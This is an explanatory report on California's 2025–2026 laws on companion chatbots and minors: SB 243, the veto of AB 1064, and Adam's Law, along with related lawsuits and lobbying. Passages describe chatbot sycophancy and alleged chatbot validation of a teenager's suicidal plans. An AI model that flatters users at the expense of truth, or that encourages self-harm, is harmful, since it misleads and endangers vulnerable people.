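# California's October 2025 laws on AI chatbots and child safety, and the veto of AB 1064

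## What did Newsom decide on 13 October 2025, and what led to it?

On 13 October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on artificial intelligence and children's online safety, but vetoed AB 1064, which would have put the strictest limits on children's use of chatbots. Much of the debate was about companion chatbots, AI systems that talk like a person and can sustain a relationship with a user.

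Four of the bills he signed matter here. (The prefix shows where a bill began: SB for the state Senate, AB for the Assembly, the larger lower house.)

- SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, obliges operators, meaning those who make companion chatbots available to users in California, to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to add some protections for minors, meaning people under 18.
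- AB 1043, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, makes operating systems and app stores tell apps which age bracket a user falls in.
- AB 621, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, strengthens the hand of victims of deepfake pornography (fabricated sexual images of real people) against third parties who knowingly help to spread it.
- AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, stops those who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

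The vetoed bill, AB 1064 or the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was also Bauer-Kahan's. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025) gives only part of this. It lists sixteen bills, but nine are marked with an asterisk as "previously signed". One of the nine is SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's law on the developers of large AI models, which was therefore signed before 13 October. The seven new ones are the four above plus AB 56 (warning labels on social media), AB 853 (AI transparency) and SB 50 (connected devices).

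That announcement does not mention AB 1064. *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), a separate notice from the same day, lists the bill among 49 vetoes on subjects from menopause to outdoor advertising. The vetoes include three other technology bills: SB 7 on automated decisions in employment, SB 11 on AI technology and SB 771 on the liability of social media platforms. The notice does not list the four signings.

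### Companion chatbots and the teenagers who use them

The two chatbot bills used different definitions, but both reached well beyond the obvious examples of companion chatbots, which are services like Character.AI. On these services, people chat with characters, mostly made by other users, that may play a friend, a lover or a therapist.

*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, sets out SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. It is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, adapts its human-like responses to the user and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", such as by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. A system that can do this meets the definition even if the company built it for homework or computer code. SB 243 exempts chatbots for customer service and internal productivity, characters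 in video games and stand-alone voice-activated devices, but a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT does more than any of these. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* gave ChatGPT as its example of what the law covers.

AB 1064 took its definition from a New York law. The official legislative analysis of the vetoed bill, *Governor's Veto* (2025), lists three features that a system had to combine in simulating a sustained human-like relationship:

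1. It retains information about the user and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep it going.
2. It asks questions about emotions that the user did not prompt.
3. It keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Here too there were exemptions, for example for chatbots *solely* for customer service or technical assistance. The word "solely" matters, because an assistant that fixes spreadsheets and also asks how its user has been feeling does not qualify. The analysis concludes that the definition took in general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships, and it gives a version of ChatGPT as the example. (New York's law already dealt with suicide and self-harm, which makes the boast in the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* a little generous.)

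General assistants can behave like companions partly because of how they are trained. Developers adjust their models with human feedback, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so the models become prone to flattery, which specialists call sycophancy. Earlier in 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering. The committee's 2026 analysis also cites a study by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often, on average, than answers from crowdsourced humans. The study does not measure harm to minors, but it suggests that sycophancy is common and not limited to products sold as companions.

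Legislators' figures on teenagers' use of AI companions came from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064. (In California a sponsor is usually an outside organisation that backs a bill and campaigns for it.) In a letter quoted in *Governor's Veto*, the group and its allies wrote that by May 2025 nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. About one in three used them for social purposes or relationships. Roughly a third of users reported bad experiences, which in the letter include feeling uncomfortable with a chatbot's behaviour and choosing to confide something serious in AI instead of a person.

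The passage gives no sample size, question wording or threshold for "regularly", and its writers wanted the bill to pass. What a survey calls "AI companions" may also not match either bill's definition. The figures are decent evidence that use was common, but weak evidence of how many teenagers had formed an attachment to a chatbot, and even weaker evidence of how many came to harm.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

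Two lawsuits by bereaved parents made the bills urgent. The parents' claims about the chatbots remain allegations, since one case was settled and the other is still before the court.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Garcia alleged that her son died as a result of extensive and intimate interactions with the platform's chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

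Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability, which holds makers responsible for defective products. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the ruling did not determine what caused Sewell's death. The parties have since settled, so no jury will weigh the evidence. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision, and that it was looking for a buyer.

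Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers meant to prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market for profit.

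OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer in November 2025, it attributed the harm at least in part to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and pointed to terms of use that forbade asking for advice about self-harm, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, and it submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. The two positions could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still do damage in between, but the court must decide whether ChatGPT did.

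In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the Raine case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT, so one judge handles them together. Only two of the eight cases that the lawyers described when they asked for coordination involved minors, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

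By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central legal question, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, was still open. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, the families can't rely on strict product liability, which would require them to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless.

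Only Setzer's death preceded the California bills. Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025 and Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 on 20 February, when Adam Raine was still alive. The Setzer case was part of the push for SB 243 from the start, and Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference and testified for the bill at several hearings. The Raine family sued about two weeks before the final votes, and Padilla then wrote to every member of the Legislature about the case. By that time SB 243 had already passed the Senate, and two Assembly committees had approved it with one vote against in each. The Raine case may well have strengthened this existing support.

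### From the Legislature to the governor's desk

A California bill goes through committees and then to a vote of the full house where it began. The other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must accept the changes ("concur") before the bill can go to the governor.

LegiScan's *CA SB243* shows how long this takes even for a popular bill. SB 243 went through the Senate's committees on the judiciary and on health without a single vote against, then waited eleven days on the "suspense file", where the appropriations committee parks bills that would cost the state money. The Assembly sent it through three more committees and amended it on the floor on 4 September. AB 1064 took a similar route, and senators narrowed it considerably on the way. The two bills ran almost side by side:

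| Stage | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 30 January 2025 | 20 February 2025 |
| Passed by the first house | Senate, 3 June | Assembly, 2 June |
| Passed by the second house | Assembly, 10 September, 59–1 | Senate, 10 September, 31–6 |
| Changes accepted by the first house | Senate, 11 September, 33–3 | Assembly, 11 September, 60–8 |
| Governor's decision | Signed, 13 October | Vetoed, 13 October |

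On the day of the last votes, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, announced an inquiry into seven technology companies over possible harm to minors from their chatbots (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*).

Legislators treated the bills as compatible, passing both by wide margins within the same two days. The committee's 2026 analysis calls AB 1064 "complementary" to SB 243. Newsom could have signed both. People outside the Legislature did see a choice between them. LAist reported that SB 243 had divided the technology industry from child-safety advocates, who thought AB 1064 offered better protection.

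The governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The state constitution gives him thirty days to decide on bills still on his desk when the Legislature adjourns in September, which is why he acted on so many bills on 13 October. After he signs a bill, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number and its text becomes part of one of the state's codes. SB 243 is Chapter 677 of 2025, belongs to the Business and Professions Code and took effect on 1 January 2026.

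A few legal terms recur in all these laws. A *private right of action* lets an injured person sue under a law that otherwise only the state could enforce in court. SB 243 contains one. A *civil penalty* is a sum that a public prosecutor can recover from someone who breaks a law, without a criminal case. *Actual knowledge* means knowing a fact, here a user's age, rather than being able to guess it. SB 243's special duties towards minors apply only to users the operator knows are under 18.

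A governor who vetoes a bill returns it to the house where it began with a veto message, a letter explaining his objections. The message doesn't bind him or the Legislature, but it is evidence of his reasons. In his message on AB 1064, Newsom supported the bill's aim but warned that its restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of the chatbots it covered. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

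The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) gives the Senate figure. AB 1064 had passed with 60 votes in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate, more than an override required. But some legislators who supported the bill might not have voted to override the governor, especially since he belonged to the majority party and had just offered to negotiate a replacement. FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* records that the Assembly struck AB 1064 from its file on 22 January 2026, which left the veto in place.

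## Why did Newsom veto AB 1064, and does his reason hold?

Newsom wrote that he vetoed AB 1064 because it might end up banning minors from conversational AI altogether. The bill's text supports him only in part. Its test was strict enough that operators might well have kept minors away from everything it defined as a companion chatbot. But a chatbot met that definition only if it combined three features, so an operator could have avoided the test by removing one of them.

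### What AB 1064 would have forbidden

AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that reached the governor. The bill covered only chatbots with all three features of New York's definition of a companion chatbot: memory, unprompted emotional questions and a continuing personal dialogue.

The bill also exempted some systems even if they had all three features. These were systems that a business used solely for customer service or internal purposes, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance.

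An operator could not offer any other companion chatbot to a Californian under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these things:

1. Encouraging the child towards self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating.
2. Offering the child mental health therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help.
3. Encouraging the child to harm others or break the law.
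4. Engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child.
5. Putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.
6. Optimising engagement in a way that overrides the guardrails against the first five.

Until the end of 2026, AB 1064 would have counted a user as a child only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was one. From 1 January 2027, an operator would have had to treat users as children unless it had reasonably determined that they were not. The bill copied this rule from SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds.

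The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation, without showing that any child was harmed. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees. The bill did not define what counted as one violation. If a court had counted each child separately, an operator that offered a forbidden chatbot to 1,000 minors could have faced $25 million in penalties.

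Even so, this bill was much narrower than the one Bauer-Kahan introduced. The original would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, and required developers to classify their systems by risk. The last big cut came on 5 September 2025, five days before the Senate voted. According to the Senate's floor analysis, available through FastDemocracy, senators removed a restriction on training AI with children's information, protections for whistleblowers, and the category of "covered products", which had extended the bill beyond companion chatbots. Elsewhere, apparently by mistake, the same analysis still describes the bill as regulating "covered products".

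### The veto message

Newsom began his veto message, printed in full in *Governor's Veto*, by acknowledging that the problem was real. He referred to "a handful of disturbing instances" and later called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent".

Newsom also pointed to SB 243, which he said already deals with suicide, self-harm and sexually explicit material, and with reminders that the chatbot is not human. He did not claim that it covers drugs, disordered eating, unsupervised therapy or sycophancy, all of which AB 1064 listed.

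Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He did not say which words in the bill would have this effect. He also described the bill as restricting "conversational AI tools", a far larger group than companion chatbots under AB 1064's definition. A few sentences later he dropped the "may" and argued against "preventing their use of these tools altogether", as if the ban were certain.

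His argument about education depends on that larger group. He wrote that adolescents must learn to use AI safely, which includes understanding how it works and checking its output for bias and misinformation. This is a sensible reason not to ban teenagers from AI, but a much weaker reason to let them use a chatbot that simulates a relationship, since a student can learn to spot misinformation with one that doesn't.

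Newsom ended his veto message by promising another bill that would build on SB 243. His office did not respond when Axios asked about his objection, so it remained unclear what would satisfy him.

### The industry's case

Opponents drew their best argument from the words "not foreseeably capable." A language model generates each answer anew, so testing cannot prove that it will never give a bad one. In a letter quoted in *Governor's Veto*, a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wrote that it was unclear how a general-purpose model could comply without shutting out everyone under 18. The coalition gave the example of a question about losing weight. Most users would find the answer helpful, but a user with an eating disorder might take it as encouragement, and the model cannot detect a disorder that the user has not disclosed.

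The Legislature accidentally strengthened this argument by declaring in the bill's opening findings that safety measures work less well in long conversations. An operator could therefore hardly argue in court that a lapse in a long conversation was unforeseeable.

The coalition also attacked the definition, arguing in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) that most chatbots remember context and will discuss personal matters if the user raises them. That means coverage depends mostly on whether a chatbot asks unprompted emotional questions, and the bill did not define "emotion-based". The coalition suggested that even asking whether a user needs anything might count, because a desire is an emotion, but that is a stretch. Its better example is a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state, which mental health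 professionals often recommend.

Parts of the letter seem to be about an older draft. The coalition objected to the words "developer" and "intended to be used", which do not appear in the final prohibition. It also worried about technical support chatbots, which the final text largely excluded. The coalition estimated that the bill could cost the state between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. That estimate assumes that California would miss out on most of the economic gains from AI, which a bill about minors and companion chatbots could not plausibly cause.

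The fifth item on the list, about validation and factual accuracy, drew a separate objection about how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. The Santa example exposes a flaw, since a chatbot that says yes puts the child's belief ahead of the facts, and the bill made no exception for kindness. The sick-parent example is weaker, because a chatbot can answer gently, or suggest talking to a trusted adult, without affirming anything false.

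Writing for the trade group NetChoice, Lilly (2025) argued in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* that this item would make the government decide what is true and would drive expressions of religious faith off the platforms. He wrote that chatbots for minors would have to "prioritize factual accuracy", but that phrase is not in the bill. AB 1064 targeted chatbots that flatter users at the expense of truth or safety, and did not require them to fact-check every belief. Still, a court applying it would sometimes have had to decide what was accurate, which would be difficult in matters of faith.

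Both groups expected the bill to face First Amendment problems. CCIA's coalition cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It is unclear how far that precedent applies, because the courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in the Setzer case was not convinced, early in the case, that it is. Newsom did not give free speech as a reason for the veto.

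### The supporters' reply and the lobbying

Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill targeted the most harmful characteristics of chatbots, including erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools. She had earlier called the bill's principle "safe by design" in an interview with Lima-Strong (2025) in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Under this principle, operators should not offer a chatbot to children unless they can rule out that it will encourage a child to self-harm. Supporters therefore did not need to show that today's companion chatbots could meet this standard.

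The bill deliberately covered more than companion apps. Common Sense Media and its allies had argued that the features that create attachment regularly appear in products not meant to provide company, and the Legislature adopted this argument as one of its findings.

Supporters of AB 1064 blamed the veto on tech industry lobbying. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in her office's release, *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*, that Newsom had sided with Big Tech over more than 150 bereaved families. The release gives no source for that number.

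Lima-Strong found that two industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each disclosed spending nearly $200,000 in the first half of 2025. CCIA disclosed $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, disclosed $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. The American Innovators Network also spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads in three months, over two dozen of them against AB 1064. Tech Oversight California, a campaign group on the opposite side from the industry groups, counted at least $2.5 million in spending by tech companies and their coalitions over six months, according to WIND AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

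None of these totals is for AB 1064 alone, and the same problem affects the later figures. In February 2026 Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found this hard to verify but thought she had a point. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million. Spending by both jumped in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064 among their bills. (She also said that the lobbying had kept the bill from reaching the governor's desk. It reached him on 23 September.)

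Newsom clearly heard the industry's case, but the public record doesn't show whether lobbying caused the veto. His reason closely matched the industry's, and two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that his office had been consulted on late amendments to SB 243, which CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had by then come to prefer to AB 1064. But supporters of AB 1064 had access too. Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, appeared with Bauer-Kahan at a Common Sense Media event in August and called regulation essential. Newsom also didn't give the industry everything it wanted. Lilly had asked him to veto five bills, and he vetoed three and signed two. TechNet and the American Innovators Network still opposed SB 243 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*), and he signed that as well.

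### Testing the ban argument on a homework assistant

Suppose a company offers teenagers a homework assistant that stores details from earlier sessions, such as a student's trouble with fractions and liking for football examples. If the student brings up worries about exams, the assistant will discuss them, over several sessions if needed. It never asks about feelings unprompted.

Now suppose the company adds a check-in, so the assistant opens with "You seemed stressed last week. How are you feeling today?" The table compares these two versions with a third, which keeps the check-in but deletes its memory after each session, so it can ask only a general question.

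| Version | Remembers the student | Asks unprompted emotional questions | Keeps up a personal dialogue | Companion chatbot under AB 1064? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| With check-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| With check-in, no memory | No | Yes | Only within a session | No |

AB 1064 would not have covered the original version of the homework assistant, because it never asked how the student felt. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, wrote that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition", but an ordinary homework assistant like this one doesn't. That should have worried the bill's supporters as much as it reassures its critics, because the bill would not have applied even if the assistant had given a student dangerous advice about dieting.

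With the check-in, the assistant has all three features. The company might claim the exclusion for research or technical assistance, but that would be difficult because the assistant must be "solely" for those purposes, and asking about stress is neither.

The company could take its product back out of the bill's scope by switching off the check-in for minors. Until 2027, it would have had to do this only for users it knew to be under 18. After that, it would have needed a reasonable way to tell who was an adult, or had to switch the feature off for everyone. This would have cost money, and some adults would have lost a feature they liked, but teenagers could still have gotten help with fractions.

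The boundary is unclear, though. If a student writes "I failed my chemistry test" and the assistant asks how they feel about it, reasonable people could disagree about whether the question goes "beyond a direct response to a user prompt." Models also don't follow instructions perfectly, and the bill did not specify how often a chatbot must ask them before it qualifies. The operator of a general assistant like ChatGPT would therefore have had to restrict such questions more than the bill strictly required.

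If the company instead keeps the check-in and tries to pass the test, the result depends on the meaning of "foreseeably capable", which the bill did not define. On a strict reading, a chatbot fails if anyone could foresee it doing a listed thing even once, perhaps after a determined teenager has spent hours coaxing it. Probably no current language model would pass. On a looser reading, based on negligence law, a chatbot fails only if a reasonable operator would expect it to do a listed thing even after careful testing and with good safeguards in place. A well-built assistant might pass that. The bill's wording allows either reading, and it offered no testing standard and no defence for an operator who had taken reasonable care. With $25,000 at stake for each violation, a cautious company would have planned for the strict reading.

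Newsom had a point about companion chatbots as AB 1064 defined them, since the bill might well have closed them to minors. He was wrong to extend that point to conversational AI in general. Even CCIA had been more careful a month earlier, predicting in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025) that adolescents would lose access to "many chatbots". Newsom's prediction could still have come true if companies had found it easier to exclude minors than to build a separate version for them, but the text of the bill did not require them to do so.

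### Character.AI shuts minors out

Character.AI made such a decision without the law. On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after the veto, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and then lower the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and the company would add a new age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

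The company said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That reasoning goes further than AB 1064, which would have allowed minors to use a companion chatbot if its operator could rule out the listed harms. Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits against the company or cite any internal safety research. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, called the decision a "good first step". But she told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages, or considered what suddenly losing a chatbot might do to young people who depended on it.

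The decision gives Newsom's prediction some support. Under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI excluded minors from its main product rather than try to make it safe for them. But that product was simulated relationships, so the company had less else to offer minors than the maker of a general assistant would. OpenAI, which was also facing a string of lawsuits, instead launched a separate version of its chatbot for teens with extra protections in August 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Neither company was acting under AB 1064, and OpenAI's choice doesn't show that its teen version would have passed the bill's test.

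Character.AI went bankrupt a year after the ban, but the ban may not have been the cause. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the loss of its younger users. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was also burning through a lot of cash.

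### No override

Although the bill had passed with two-thirds majorities, neither house held an override vote. GovBuddy's *AB 1064* lists the Assembly's last action, on 22 January 2026, as "Consideration of Governor's veto stricken from file". The Assembly did the same that day with at least two unrelated bills that Newsom had vetoed, according to LegiPlex and GovBuddy, so this looks like a routine step rather than a judgment on his reasons.

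## What does SB 243 require, and how did the 2026 law change it?

SB 243 requires operators to plan for users who talk about suicide and to give some extra protection to users they know are minors, but little else. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, keeps SB 243's duties towards users of all ages but replaces its rules for minors with a much longer set, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

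### SB 243's duties towards every user

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text, takes up six sections of the Business and Professions Code, 22601 to 22606. Its definition of a companion chatbot has three conditional exclusions. A bot is exempt if it is used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A video game character is exempt if it discusses only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A smart speaker is exempt if it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses, so one that remembers its owner's personal problems might not qualify.

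Operators owe users of any age the following:

- A notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- A protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. An operator without a protocol may not let its chatbot engage with users at all.
- Details of that protocol on the operator's website.
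- A warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. A court would have to decide whether a protocol was adequate if the chatbot repeatedly referred a user to crisis services, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, but also produced the content the protocol was meant to prevent.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. They must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the lawyers Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd (2026) point out in *SB 243* that the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable. A rise in referrals will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that more users were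 in distress or that a chatbot had become better at detecting it.

The July 2027 date applies only to these reports. SB 243's other duties began on 1 January 2026, although the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, gave July 2027 as the effective date of the whole law.

### The extra duties towards minors

If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are interacting with AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct, or from directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct.

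This rule is narrower than Newsom implied in his veto message on AB 1064, when he described SB 243 as already dealing with sexually explicit material. A chatbot that wrote an erotic scene with a 14-year-old user in words alone, without urging the child to do anything, would probably not breach it.

Padilla tried to widen the rule in 2026 with SB 300. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the bill would have removed the words "institute reasonable measures" and covered "facilitating the exchange of" sexually explicit material, whether visual or not. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that an operator could then be liable for a single failure, however careful it had been. The committee's staff replied that this, if true, "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". The Senate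 had passed the bill 38–0, but the bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August (CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026)).

### A seven-hour conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old gives her real age when she signs up for a companion chatbot, then chats with it from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m. The operator must tell her that she is talking to AI. SB 243 doesn't specify when, but the start of the chat is the obvious time. The operator must send her a reminder by 5 p.m. and another by 8 p.m. If she writes that she wants to hurt herself, the operator must refer her to a crisis service.

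Suppose a software fault stops the 8 p.m. reminder. If this injured her, she could sue for her actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If both reminders failed, she might claim $2,000, but the operator could argue that one fault in one conversation is a single violation. The law doesn't specify how to count the violations in this case, or whether the three hours start again if she stops for dinner.

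If the same fault affected 10,000 minors, the minimum damages could reach $10 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* noted that the right to sue had drawn attention for this reason, and TechNet had warned legislators about lawsuits over a glitch in the three-hour notice.

But each of those minors would have to show an "injury in fact" that resulted from the violation. In other areas of law, this phrase means a concrete harm, and a missing notice may not be one. If the 15-year-old says she lost a night's sleep, she would need to prove that a reminder would have made her log off. That would be hard, because she had already ignored the one at 5 p.m. The injury requirement makes trivial lawsuits less of a danger than TechNet feared, but it also weakens the law, which has no civil penalties of its own.

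### Lost supporters and a thin record

Some child-safety advocates turned against SB 243 in its final days. Bennett's (2025) analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)*, attributed their opposition to amendments made on 4 September 2025. These limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and added the exclusions for smart speakers and video games.

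The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, withdrew its support and called the result "little more than value signaling". Its best argument was that the duties towards minors depend on an operator's actual knowledge that a user is a minor, so an operator can avoid them by not finding out. Its complaint about the video game exemption was weaker, because the exemption doesn't cover characters that can discuss self-harm. After the signing, Common Sense Media's James Steyer called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", Newsday reported, while OpenAI praised it.

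There is still little evidence of how well the law works. No lawsuit under SB 243 seems to have attracted much notice, and the Raine case concerns events before the law took effect. In mid-2026 TechNet told the Legislature there was "no empirical record" by which to judge the law. Meta and OpenAI announced new parental controls in autumn 2025, before the law applied. In its July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented such measures as responses to lawsuits and growing concern about children.

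### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Newsom had promised to work with legislators on another bill, but OpenAI and Common Sense Media first tried to take the issue to voters. They had proposed rival ballot measures, which they merged on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would require age checks, ban advertising targeted at children, and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. The alliance was a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media backed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

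Other advocates distrusted the measure. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the advocacy group Children Now later wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign.

Legislators had introduced two parallel bills on 17 February that later built on the measure's framework. AB 2023, by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, passed the Assembly 66–8, and Padilla's SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0. On 30 August, AB 2023 went to the inactive file at Padilla's request (LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026)). SB 1119, with Wicks and Bauer-Kahan now among its authors, cleared the Legislature the next day.

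The Assembly amended SB 1119 on 28 August, three days before the final vote (LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026)). One change narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo. Gizmodo also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to lobby Newsom, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. It is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments. OpenAI publicly supported the bill shortly before it passed.

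### What Adam's Law requires

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but operators can no longer avoid their duties by not knowing a user's age. SB 1119's chaptered text requires an operator to use the age signals that AB 1043 provides or, where those don't work, to make a reasonable determination of age. An operator that does neither must give all users the protections for minors.

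An operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must also set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- No memory of earlier conversations, with exceptions for some 16- and 17-year-olds.
- No push notifications.
- At most one hour in a single session.
- At most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

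The 15-year-old's seven-hour conversation would therefore end after one hour. She could start another, but would reach her daily limit an hour later. She could still move to another company's chatbot, because each operator counts only time spent on its own products.

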